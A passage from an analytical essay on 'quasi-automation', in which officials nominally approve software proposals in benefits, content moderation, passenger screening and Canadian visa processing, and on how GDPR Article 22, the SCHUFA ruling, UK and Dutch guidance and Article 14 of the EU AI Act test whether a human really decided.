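| Access to information | She sees the income figure but not the claimant's letters | Quasi-automation |
| Agency | She may reject any proposal, but rejected three of the last 3,000 | Probably quasi-automation |

A claimant writes to explain that his employer paid two months' wages at once. The official can't see the letter, so she approves the proposal and his benefit stops. Wagner's criteria work well here for identifying both the problem and what the agency could change.

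If the agency cuts her workload to 37 cases a day, trains her in the law, protects her from lawsuits and lets her write her own reasons, most of the answers improve. But she still can't see the letter, so she will make the same mistake more slowly. For this claimant, access to information matters more than all the other improvements combined.

Wagner's wording partly reflects this difference. Time, qualification, liability, support and adaptation are indicators that make quasi-automation more or less likely. But he writes that the person "must" have the relevant information and "should" have the authority to change the decision, so these two are requirements. He still puts all seven in one list and does not say whether failing a requirement is enough to make a process quasi-automated.

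Wagner also gives no weights or thresholds for his criteria, so two investigators could apply them honestly to the same office and disagree. One might decide that good support makes up for a shortage of time, and the other that nothing could. Wagner illustrates his argument with cases, but he did not test whether different people using the criteria would reach the same result.

The liability criterion can also flag officials who do decide. A senior tax inspector might have ample time, legal training, the whole file and real authority, and also be heavily liable for her mistakes. On Wagner's list, her liability is a warning sign, yet he also writes that people with more agency should accept more liability. The two positions are compatible if liability is suspicious only when it is out of proportion to control. But then an investigator has to establish how much control the inspector has before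 judging whether her liability is suspicious. Liability is better evidence of why an organisation wants someone in the process than of whether she decides.

The agency criterion can also misclassify officials who, like the Ontario caseworkers, make their real choices when they enter the data.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) described a similar mismatch between control and blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technological system.

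One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the aircraft handed primary control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it to recover from a stall. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot began to correct it, the warning came back. French investigators also identified problems with training and with the system's feedback, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

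The pilots had more than four minutes, far longer than Wagner's 30 to 40 seconds, and authority over the aircraft. But they lacked clear information, and two of them had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. The crash is a good reason to examine more than time and formal authority.

Elish's account of aviation is much less favourable than Wagner's. An American regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this. An autopilot counts as having worked correctly for certification purposes if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Both accounts can be accurate, because the European regulation Wagner discusses concerns the treatment of staff after incidents. But together they make aviation as a whole a doubtful model of shared responsibility.

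Elish's claim does not depend on anyone's motive, since a moral crumple zone can arise by accident. She writes about public perceptions of blame, whereas Wagner is mainly concerned with legal liability. She does not think the operator always takes the blame. When a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became public.

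She expects moral crumple zones mostly after highly publicised accidents, and wrongly stopped benefits rarely get publicity. When the Dutch student finance agency's fraud checks turned out to be discriminatory, the state accepted liability. Wagner's claim that the nominal decision-maker carries the blame is therefore less secure for benefits agencies than for cars and aircraft, but his point about lost safeguards does not depend on that claim.

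### Applying the rules on automation to quasi-automation

Wagner proposes extending the rules for fully automated decisions to quasi-automated ones. The law would set minimum standards for the human's role, and an organisation that failed to meet them could no longer avoid the rules by having a human present. In the invented benefits office, claimants would regain the safeguards even though an official had approved every decision.

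The agency could then remove the official, since employing her no longer brought a legal advantage, or give her the time, training and information to decide properly. Wagner hopes organisations would improve the job, which would also benefit the workers, but he accepts that such workers might become less relevant. Many agencies might prefer full automation with safeguards if having officials decide costs much more than having them approve.

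A legislator who adopted the proposal would have to turn Wagner's criteria, which are matters of degree, into a yes-or-no test, and an agency could then design the official's job to barely pass it. The law could instead apply the safeguards whenever a machine proposes the outcome, however carefully an official considers it. Agencies would then have no reason to hire a nominal decision-maker, but those whose officials really decide would have extra duties.

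More recent work raises doubts about relying on human involvement. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warned that adding a human does not in itself improve outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, argues that the GDPR's right to a human decision has failed in all its purposes, from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity, and that the law needs other ways to foster human agency. Wagner himself told the Canadian parliamentarians that people often decide badly, and that the best decisions tend to come from a good combination of humans and machines. His proposal would stop an agency from gaining a legal advantage by employing someone who only approves, but claimants would still need effective safeguards. For instance, a right to ask for human intervention would help little if the second official also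 had three minutes and could not see the letter.

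## Content moderators and border officials

Wagner's examples of quasi-automated workers were drivers of partly self-driving cars, people who review posts for Facebook, and police officers who search air passengers. Visa officers, who decide applications that software has already sorted, do work closer to that of tax and benefits officials. Software influences which cases the reviewers, police officers and visa officers see or how they handle them, but their power to decide varies a good deal.

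### How a post reaches a moderator

When Facebook users report a post, software determines whether a person will look at it. According to Wagner, this depends on how many users have complained and what about, how urgent Facebook considers the matter, and whether the media have covered it. Complaints from judges or police officers carry extra weight. Facebook dealt quickly with reports of self-harm or child sexual abuse. According to anecdotal reports, dozens of users had to complain about most other posts before anyone looked at them.

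The complaint threshold settles some cases before a moderator can act. If the threshold is 30 complaints and eight pupils report a post that humiliates a classmate, no moderator sees the post, however clearly it breaks the rules.

In January 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism and fraud. For less serious violations, it would wait for a user to report them, which made users' reports more important in deciding what moderators see. Meta also estimated that one or two in every ten of the removals it made in December 2024 might have been mistakes.

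### Less than 29 seconds

Moderators typically have a few seconds for each item, and Wagner cites a book reporting that low-paid workers in the Philippines handled thousands of cases a day. A moderator working an eight-hour shift without breaks has 28.8 seconds per item if she reviews 1,000 items, and 9.6 seconds if she reviews 3,000. In 9.6 seconds she can probably recognise a photograph of a beheading, but she can't watch a two-minute video or find out whether a man who posted a racist slogan was endorsing or mocking it.

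Another algorithm then checks the moderator's decisions for validity and consistency. She can remove an item or leave it up, but she can't change the policy. At one time the rules allowed pictures of crushed heads as long as no insides were showing, and a moderator who thought this absurd still had to apply them.

Wagner compares content moderation to labelling a large dataset and doubts that moderators are really decision-makers. He suggests that Facebook employed them partly because software could not yet do the job, and partly to give the impression that people were in control.

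However, if moderators do something that software can't, they are not simply approving its output. A user's report may reach a moderator after software has ranked it but not classified the post. She then makes the decision herself, even if she is rushed. The term quasi-automation fits better when software has already classified a picture as a violation and she only confirms this. To find out how often that happens, a researcher would need to know how often moderators reject the software's classifications, and Wagner gives no figures.

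Under Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, a platform must decide a user's complaint about a removal under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. This applies only to the complaint, so software can still make the original decision alone. The article also does not specify how long anyone must spend on a complaint, so a platform might try to comply by having a moderator confirm the software's answer in five seconds, much as Wagner feared that companies would use nominal humans to avoid the GDPR's safeguards. The requirement for qualified staff makes this harder, but even qualified staff need enough time to apply their expertise.

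### Searching passengers to test the software

Airlines keep a passenger name record for each booking, including the route and means of payment. In the systems Wagner describes, software uses these records to estimate how likely each passenger is to be, for example, a drug smuggler. Police forces may add social media data bought from private companies. The police choose a probability threshold, and officers at the border search the passengers who exceed it.

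An officer can in theory decline to search someone, but Wagner thinks this is very unlikely, partly because the police also use the searches to test the software. They learn something about their criteria even when a suitcase contains no drugs. If officers skipped everyone who looked harmless, the results would be harder to interpret.

The people who run the system can adjust it. Wagner imagines them adding "ticket paid in cash" as a factor and finding that they caught 14 smugglers that day, up from six the day before. But these numbers alone don't show that the system has improved. If the police caught six smugglers in 60 searches and then 14 in 200, the success rate fell from 10 to 7 per cent, and the number of innocent people searched rose from 54 to 186. If the police search only flagged passengers, they also can't tell how many smugglers the software missed. To find out, they would have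 to search some of the other passengers at random.

Wagner's evidence that officers search everyone the software flags is thin. He cites conversations with people he calls knowledgeable and an article about predictive policing. He bases his claim that the officers are personally liable for mistakes on conversations with people who implemented the passenger-record rules in several EU countries or negotiated the agreements. He does not say how many people he spoke to or which countries they worked in. They may well have been right, but other researchers can't check what they told him.

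Wagner cites a 2014 publication by Frontex, the EU's border agency, which says border guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. He thinks officers would have little more time to assess the software's results. But the figure describes a guard with the traveller in front of him. EU law requires airlines to send passenger records 24 to 48 hours before departure and again when boarding closes, so an analyst may have hours to examine a match.

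The officer who searches a passenger also does more than approve an output, because he decides what to do next based on what he finds. If he really can't decline to search, the software in effect determines who is searched, and in that limited sense the process is quasi-automated. The people who adjust the criteria have much more influence than he does over who comes under suspicion, as do the data analysts whom Zouridis and colleagues describe in the Dutch tax authority.

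### The 2022 ruling on passenger records

In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive that governs these records but interpreted it narrowly. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, had brought the case. The directive already required a person to review each match before a passenger-data unit passed it to the police. The Court added that national authorities must give reviewers clear and objective criteria.

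It also ruled out machine-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human involvement. A reviewer might not be able to tell why such a system had produced a match, so her review would be of little use. The police may compare passenger records only with databases of people or objects that they are looking for or are under an alert. This rule would exclude the purchased social media data in Wagner's account.

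The judgment cites European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, when individual review found that at least five out of every six people identified by automated matching were false matches. Reviewers in the passenger-data units were evidently not approving everything. The figures don't cover what happened after reviewers forwarded a name, and officers at the airport may still have searched everyone whose name they received. Since the ruling, however, a police force in the EU can't lawfully search every passenger its software flags, even to test the software, unless someone has first reviewed each match.

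### How Canada sorts visa applications

The Court of Justice wanted reviewers to understand why the software had selected someone, but Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), deliberately keeps such information from its visa officers. IRCC has used software to sort visitor visa applications from China and India since 2018, and from all other countries since January 2022, according to its briefing note for the minister, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026).

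An applicant must be both eligible and admissible. Eligibility includes being likely to leave Canada at the end of the visit, and admissibility covers security and criminal checks. The software can find an applicant eligible, but it cannot find her ineligible or decide whether she is admissible.

It does this with two sets of rules, according to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*. For Chinese applications, officers in Beijing wrote the first set from statistics, historical data and trends. Statistical software produced the second by searching past applications for combinations of facts that reliably accompanied approval or refusal. Tao (2025), in *Fair Process*, a law thesis based partly on internal documents, reports that the China model had five rules for identifying the most routine applications (Tier 1) and 159 for sorting the rest into Tiers 2 and 3.

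Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) set the threshold for Tier 1 at an overall approval rate of 99 per cent. It built Tier 3 of the China model around a refusal rate of 40 per cent, and Tier 2 contains the remaining applications. The software approves the eligibility of Tier 1 applicants, who may include people whom Canada has allowed to visit in the past ten years. Officers assess everyone else's eligibility, check every applicant's admissibility and make every final decision. Automatic approval makes the eligibility assessment of simple applications 87 per cent faster, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022).

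Refusals under this system don't fit Wagner's definition of quasi-automation, because the software never proposes a refusal for an officer to approve. Tier 1 approvals come closer, since the officer issues a visa without anyone having assessed the applicant's eligibility. She may reconsider eligibility if she notices something during her own checks. An approved applicant has little reason to complain, and the main risk is that Canada admits someone it should have refused. To guard against this, the department sends 10 per cent of Tier 1 applications to officers for a full assessment.

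In some of its other programmes, software can give some applicants final approval without an officer. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists electronic travel authorisations and an emergency travel scheme for Ukrainians among them.

### Keeping officers in the dark

Before introducing a system of this kind, a Canadian department must publish an assessment of the system's impact. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) analyses the assessment for visitor visas, which states that officers will not know the sorting rules or receive any information about the system's analysis.

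Hiding the tier from officers protects them from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows it to be wrong. An officer who saw "Tier 3" on a file might start looking for reasons to refuse, whereas one who doesn't know the tier has to form her view from the application.

The protection is incomplete because, as Tao points out, an officer who has to assess eligibility can infer that the application is in Tier 2 or 3. The 10 per cent sample makes this only slightly less certain. If half of 1,000 applications are in Tier 1, officers assess the eligibility of 50 of these and of the 500 others, so only one in 11 of the files they assess is from Tier 1. IRCC says it trains officers not to treat the absence of automatic approval as a reason to refuse, so it seems to expect them to notice. Officers would find it much harder to tell Tier 2 from Tier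 3.

The drawback is that officers can't question how the software sorted a case. This matters less for visa officers than for people who review passenger records, who need to know what produced a match to decide whether it is sound. Visa officers decide the whole application, and they can judge whether a woman will go home after her sister's wedding without knowing which rule sent them her file. For decisions on individual applications, keeping the rules from visa officers probably does more good than harm, if they have time to read each file properly.

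Keeping the rules from officers makes faults in them harder to find. Suppose one rule treats people who rent their homes as complex cases. A woman who rents would then wait longer for her visa than an otherwise identical homeowner, and the officer who eventually approves her would never learn why. If officers knew the rule, they might notice after a few dozen such cases that it was delaying harmless applicants, and report it.

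Delays can matter a great deal to applicants. Das and colleagues quote one on Reddit who wanted her parents with her when she gave birth in November and feared another refusal. Others wrote about waits of 270 days or more. In its assessment, however, the department rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The Reddit posts show how some applicants experience the process, but not whether the sorting software caused any particular delay.

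In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari says that applicants have no formal way to challenge the sorting either, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether it played a part. The 10 per cent sample can reveal people the software approved too easily, but not people it wrongly sent to a slower queue.

The staff who maintain the model are therefore in the best position to find such mistakes. The department wanted a system that people could explain, so it kept its rules as decision trees, although outside reviewers suggested trying more complex methods. But neither the officers nor the applicants see the explanation. The department could show an officer the tier and the rule after she has recorded her decision, when they could no longer influence it. She could then report a rule that seemed wrong,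 but she might also learn which kinds of applicant the software rates unfavourably and let that influence her later decisions.

### Chinook

Chinook, another of the department's tools, copies information from the case-management system into a spreadsheet, so that an officer can see several applications on one screen and process them in batches. Officers can also enter keywords that flag a possible risk, or a reason to hurry, such as a wedding. Chinook does not sort applications into tiers. The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* (2021) revealed that a group of officers had created it without legal oversight, and that the department had used it since March 2018 without telling applicants.

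The department denies that Chinook uses AI, while Tao writes that it uses AI to generate notes on cases. For quasi-automation, it matters more that Chinook, as the department describes it, doesn't propose a decision for an officer to approve. The danger is that the officer will judge an application from the summary without reading the documents.

According to an affidavit that Meurrens Law quotes, officers who open Chinook see a message saying that it does not replace reviewing documents. The program can also generate standard notes for certain refusals, and the message instructs officers to write their own if the standard ones don't reflect their reasons. But standard notes are quicker, so an officer with a long queue has an incentive to use them.

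The lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed told New Canadian Media that internal figures suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. The figure is second-hand, and the average may include routine applications on which the officer only has to check admissibility. Even if it is right, Chinook may not be the main cause. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) puts Chinook's efficiency gain at 18 to 30 per cent, which would mean that officers still spent less than three minutes on each application without it.

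An officer who refuses an application after looking at a spreadsheet for two minutes has made a poor decision, but she has made it herself, whereas one who approves a machine's refusal may not have made any decision. Officers of the first kind may still look like rubber stamps on two of Wagner's criteria, time and access to information.

Canada's Federal Court has mostly treated Chinook as irrelevant. In *Haghshenas* (2023), the judge held that a refusal must be reasonable whether or not the officer used AI. IRCC has cited the case as confirming that an officer's use of Chinook does not matter. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, interpret it more narrowly. They think that a general objection to Chinook will fail, but that an applicant may succeed if she can connect the tool to a specific error, such as a document the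 officer overlooked.

In *Safarian*, another case from 2023, the officer's notes on a student's application were mostly standard phrases that Chinook appeared to have generated. The judge set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical, not because of where the wording came from. In *Raja*, the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had made the officer miss anything.

Such evidence is hard to get, because the department deletes Chinook's spreadsheets every day. In *Mehrara* (2024), the court overturned a refusal because the officer's reasons did not adequately address the applicant's detailed evidence. The court could decide the case without the deleted material, but it warned that systematic deletion might not be best practice, particularly where the tool had shown risk indicators.

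In July 2025 IRCC began a trial of sending officers' notes with refusal letters. According to Tao, the notes don't disclose whether the officer used Chinook. The department promised an impact assessment of Chinook and expected to finish it in autumn 2023, but still lists it as "in progress".

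## Legal tests of whether a human really decided

Canada's Federal Court judged visa refusals by the officers' reasons and mostly ignored the software behind them. Under data protection law in the EU and Britain, a court may first have to decide whether a person made the decision. If an official only approved the computer's proposal, the court can treat the decision as automated, and the citizen keeps the safeguards that Wagner feared citizens would lose. Lawmakers and regulators therefore assume that outsiders can tell when a person's involvement is only nominal, but their tests use different criteria.

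### What "solely" means in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone child benefit or entry to a country would have such an effect. Article 22 prohibits these decisions unless an exception applies, so people don't have to invoke the right to be protected by it.

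A decision may be fully automated if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. Benefit and tax agencies will usually need such a law, since they rarely act under a contract or with a citizen's free consent. The safeguards must include at least the person's right to obtain human intervention, to express her view and to contest the decision.

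The EU's data protection authorities say in joint guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, so a decision can still be "solely" automated when a clerk presses the button. Their example is someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. A human reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If software recommends a refusal and an official weighs other factors before she decides, the decision is not solely automated. The organisation should also record how far people take part, and at what stage.

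An agency can prove that a reviewer has authority with one line in a job description. Competence and access to the data are harder to fake, because an investigator can compare the reviewer's training and the information on her screen with what the case required. The guidelines are vaguest about influence, since they do not specify how often a reviewer must depart from the software's output to show that she has any.

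### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach to the problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German company involved. SCHUFA tells lenders how creditworthy people are. It calculates a score, such as the probability that someone will repay a loan, by assuming that she will behave like other people who share her characteristics.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her request, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court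 asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The judges held that calculating a credit score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22. The article applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says that one "may include a measure", and the judges thought the term broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. Because software produced the score, they found that the processing was solely automated without examining what the lender's staff had done. On the effects, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

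They also pointed out that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have had no way to get an explanation of the score. SCHUFA would not have had to explain it, because on that view it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have explained it, because lenders generally don't have the information.

The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to check whether a German statute on scoring authorised SCHUFA's practice, and did not itself rule that SCHUFA had broken the law. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts, partly because the statute regulated the use of a score but not its calculation.

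The ruling narrows the loophole that worried Wagner. Suppose a city buys risk scores from a contractor and employs a clerk to refuse housing grants to applicants who score badly. Under the guidelines alone, the city could defend itself by showing that the clerk was competent and saw the file. After SCHUFA, an applicant can argue that the contractor made the decision when its software calculated the score, so the clerk's later signature makes no difference. The Dutch government accepted that Article 22 can apply even when a person takes the final decision, in a document published by the upper house of parliament (Eerste Kamer, 2025). Hamburg's data protection commissioner drew a parallel with AI systems that prepare decisions for people, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

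### How much reliance is "strong"

The judgment describes the lender's reliance on the score in at least three ways, which are not equivalent: the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the score plays a "determining role", and a bad score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". A lender that relied mostly on the score but let a good salary outweigh it might fit the first description but not the last. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders behaved, so another court with weaker evidence could reach a different result.

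Even a very high refusal rate does not show that a lender relied on the score. Suppose two lenders each refuse 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Without seeing the scores, the first lender's staff would still have refused 950 of those 980 because of their debts and incomes, while the second lender's staff would have refused only 400. The score therefore changed the outcome for 30 applicants at the first lender and 580 at the second, although both refused 98 per cent. The CJEU did not have to distinguish between these situations, because the Wiesbaden court had already found that low scores led to refusals.

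It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies when one agency both calculates a score and acts on it. The judges' argument about the gap in protection concerned "three stakeholders": the applicant, the lender and the company that produced the score. A tax office that scores returns with its own software holds all the information and can't pass the question to anyone else. But the finding that a score can be a decision rests mainly on the score's effect, which may be just as great when one agency does both.

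A broad reading could cover decisions that an official really makes herself. She might read every file, form her own view and still give a reliable score a good deal of weight. If that counts as drawing strongly on the score, her agency needs a legal basis for automated decisions. Under a narrow reading, an agency could avoid that requirement by having a clerk press a button to approve each result.

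### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which apply to decisions from 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament thus put into statute an idea that the European authorities had included only in guidelines.

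It also changed what happens when a decision fails the test. The prohibition now covers only decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, which still need a special justification. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls the new approach "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). A British agency therefore gains less than before from having a person nominally make the decision, because admitting that the machine decides usually brings extra duties rather than a ban.

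The ICO published its interpretation as a draft on 31 March 2026. The consultation ran until 29 May, and the law firm Hogan Lovells expected a final version that summer, so the wording may have changed. According to the draft, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
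- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based

She should do this in every case, before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of her part in it. Spot checks are not enough. If an agency reviews one approval in ten, as Canada's immigration department does with its simplest applications, the other nine have no human involvement.

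The draft also excludes two kinds of work in which earlier scholars thought discretion survived. Designing a system does not count as human involvement, because it happens long before any individual case. Entering the data does not count either if the system then decides. An Ontario caseworker who chose her entries to get a client the right result would have exercised discretion, but in Britain the decision would still be solely automated.

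Yet under the ICO's definition of a decision, the people who design a system's rules can still count as the ones who decide. If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept and its system rejects the others, the draft treats this as the business's own decision, because the system applies a rule that a person has set. An agency might make the same argument about a fixed traffic fine or a benefit formula. The ICO lists fines, tax liabilities and refusals of benefits among the decisions with legal effects, but its worked example of a benefit award involves profiling. The draft doesn't settle whether a formula with hundreds of conditions is still a simple rule. If it is, many of the system-level agencies that Bovens and Zouridis described could fall outside the safeguards, because their software only applies rules that people have set.

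In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the ICO had also questioned more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight. That finding covers only recruitment, so agencies that decide on benefits or taxes may do better or worse.

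### Dutch guidance and the selection of cases

In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance that it describes as an aid to organising meaningful human intervention. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that the guidance aims to make decisions more careful and to prevent unintended exclusion or discrimination. A summary of the preceding consultation, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), reports that respondents wanted practical examples and clearer definitions, including of what a "decision" is and when it affects someone significantly. Several also asked what legal status the guidance would have.

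In October 2024 the authority had already advised on a harder problem, software that selects cases for the tax administration, the benefits office and customs. According to an answer to parliamentary questions (Tweede Kamer, 2025), the authority advised that an agency needs no specific statute for automated selection if it uses the result only to decide whether to take a step such as asking questions or collecting information. Any consequences for the citizen may follow only after a person has meaningfully handled the case.

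The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, a letter about the tax administration, also requires an agency to investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination beforehand, and to check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.

The student finance agency's fraud checks show why human review at the end of a process is not enough. Inspectors looked at students' rooms before the agency penalised anyone, but even a careful visit could not correct a discriminatory choice of whom to visit. Being selected for a visit could also have serious consequences before any official considered a penalty, and the state is compensating even students whom the agency visited but never penalised.

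### The tests side by side

The European guidelines and the British draft examine the reviewer's work, while the SCHUFA judges looked at the effect of the score.

| | European guidelines | SCHUFA ruling | British draft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum; the organisation records the stage at which people take part | Not examined | No minimum; review must come before the decision takes effect |
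| Authority | Authority and competence to change the decision | The lender's freedom to decide did not prevent the score from being a decision | Discretion and authority to alter the decision, with training in the system |
| Information | All the relevant data | Lenders generally could not explain the score | The relevant data and factors on which the decision was based |
| Actual practice | Routine approval without influence does not count | Whether the recipient draws strongly on the score | Real impact on the outcome, in every case |

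Wagner put time first among his criteria for quasi-automation, but none of these tests sets a minimum review time. An investigator would have to argue indirectly, for example that a reviewer who had three minutes could not have considered a file that takes 12 minutes to read.

The European guidelines and the British draft differ on which data the official must consider, and this could change the result in the invented benefits office, where the official may reject any proposal but cannot see claimants' letters. Suppose a letter explains that an employer paid two months' wages at once. Under the European guidelines, she has not considered all the relevant data. The British draft refers to the data on which the decision was based, which on a literal reading might mean only the income figure. She would still fail the British test because she is poorly trained. If the agency trained her properly,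 it could argue that her involvement had become meaningful, and the claimant would lose his benefit even though she never saw his letter.

Citizens also struggle to prove that no human really decided, because they rarely know how an official spent her three minutes on their case. The GDPR helps them by requiring an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation's basic principles. An agency with no record of what its reviewers saw or changed is therefore in a weak position if somebody complains. However, a claimant who receives a letter signed by an official may never suspect that anything is wrong.

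### The proposed change to Article 22

On 20 November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*). Member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks could begin only once the European Parliament had its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 22 October 2026). The EU had not adopted the change by early November 2026.

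AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, says the Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The proposal would also clarify that an organisation may automate a decision that a person could have made, provided it meets the other conditions. Data protection authorities currently interpret the contract exception strictly, and do not consider automation necessary if a less intrusive method would work equally well. This point matters more to banks and employers than to benefit agencies, which would still normally need a statute.

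The governments may not support the Commission on this. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposes the change. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that an early compromise text appeared to have dropped it. But the governments negotiated for another seven months after that draft, so the draft is poor evidence of what they agreed in October.

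## Oversight duties in the EU AI Act and Canada's Directive

Under data protection law, whether a person really made the decision usually comes into question after someone complains. The EU's AI Act of 2024 and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, require agencies or their suppliers to arrange human oversight before a system goes into use. Oversight here means that a person monitors or checks the system's outputs, or can overturn them.

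Having a person sign off on decisions does not by itself exempt an agency from either regime. Article 14 of the AI Act expressly mentions systems that make recommendations to human decision-makers. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the Directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision.

The AI Act covers fewer kinds of software than the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, which probably leaves out many of the if/then programs that calculate grants and fines. The Directive covers any technology that assists or replaces a decision-maker's judgement, and lists rules-based systems among its examples.

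### What Article 14 requires of the provider

Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include software that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, the company or agency that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a copy of the article as amended up to 27 July 2026, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people who do this must be able to:

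- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

The provider must make these things possible only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it can do less for a system that could do little harm. It can build the measures into the software or identify measures for the user organisation to put in place. For example, it could hide a fraud score until the caseworker has recorded her own view, or leave the score visible and advise agencies in the manual to have caseworkers read the file first.

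The duty on automation bias is modest. A provider might argue that a warning on the login page is enough to keep caseworkers aware of the bias, but a caseworker who reads the warning every day can still approve a wrong proposal.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), Chiodo, Müller and colleagues argue that Article 14 and the GDPR take too simple a view of human involvement. They borrow a model from computability theory, the study of what machines can calculate, in which a program sometimes pauses to consult an outside source. They treat the person as that source and ask whether her answer can change the program's possible results. If it never can, she is only monitoring the program, and all she can do is stop it. She has more influence if the program asks her one question at the end and her answer can change the result, and more still if she and the program take turns.

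Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a route planner. It might offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with her from the beginning. They think the last arrangement gives people the most control and makes the process easier to explain. But it also makes it harder to say who was responsible for the result.

This distinction shows why both the power to override and the stop button matter. But the model undervalues a simple veto in benefits work. If software proposes to suspend a claimant's payments and the caseworker refuses, the claimant keeps her money, even though the model classes the caseworker as only monitoring. The caseworker still lacks a third option, such as continuing the payments while asking the claimant for a payslip.

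### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a database. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters. If two reviewers each wrongly confirm 10 of 100 false matches, and their mistakes are independent, only about one false match will be confirmed by both. If the same resemblance fools them both, or the second reviewer simply follows the first, they could both confirm the same 10.

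The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception removes the second check where people may need it most. The other duties in Article 14 still apply.

### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

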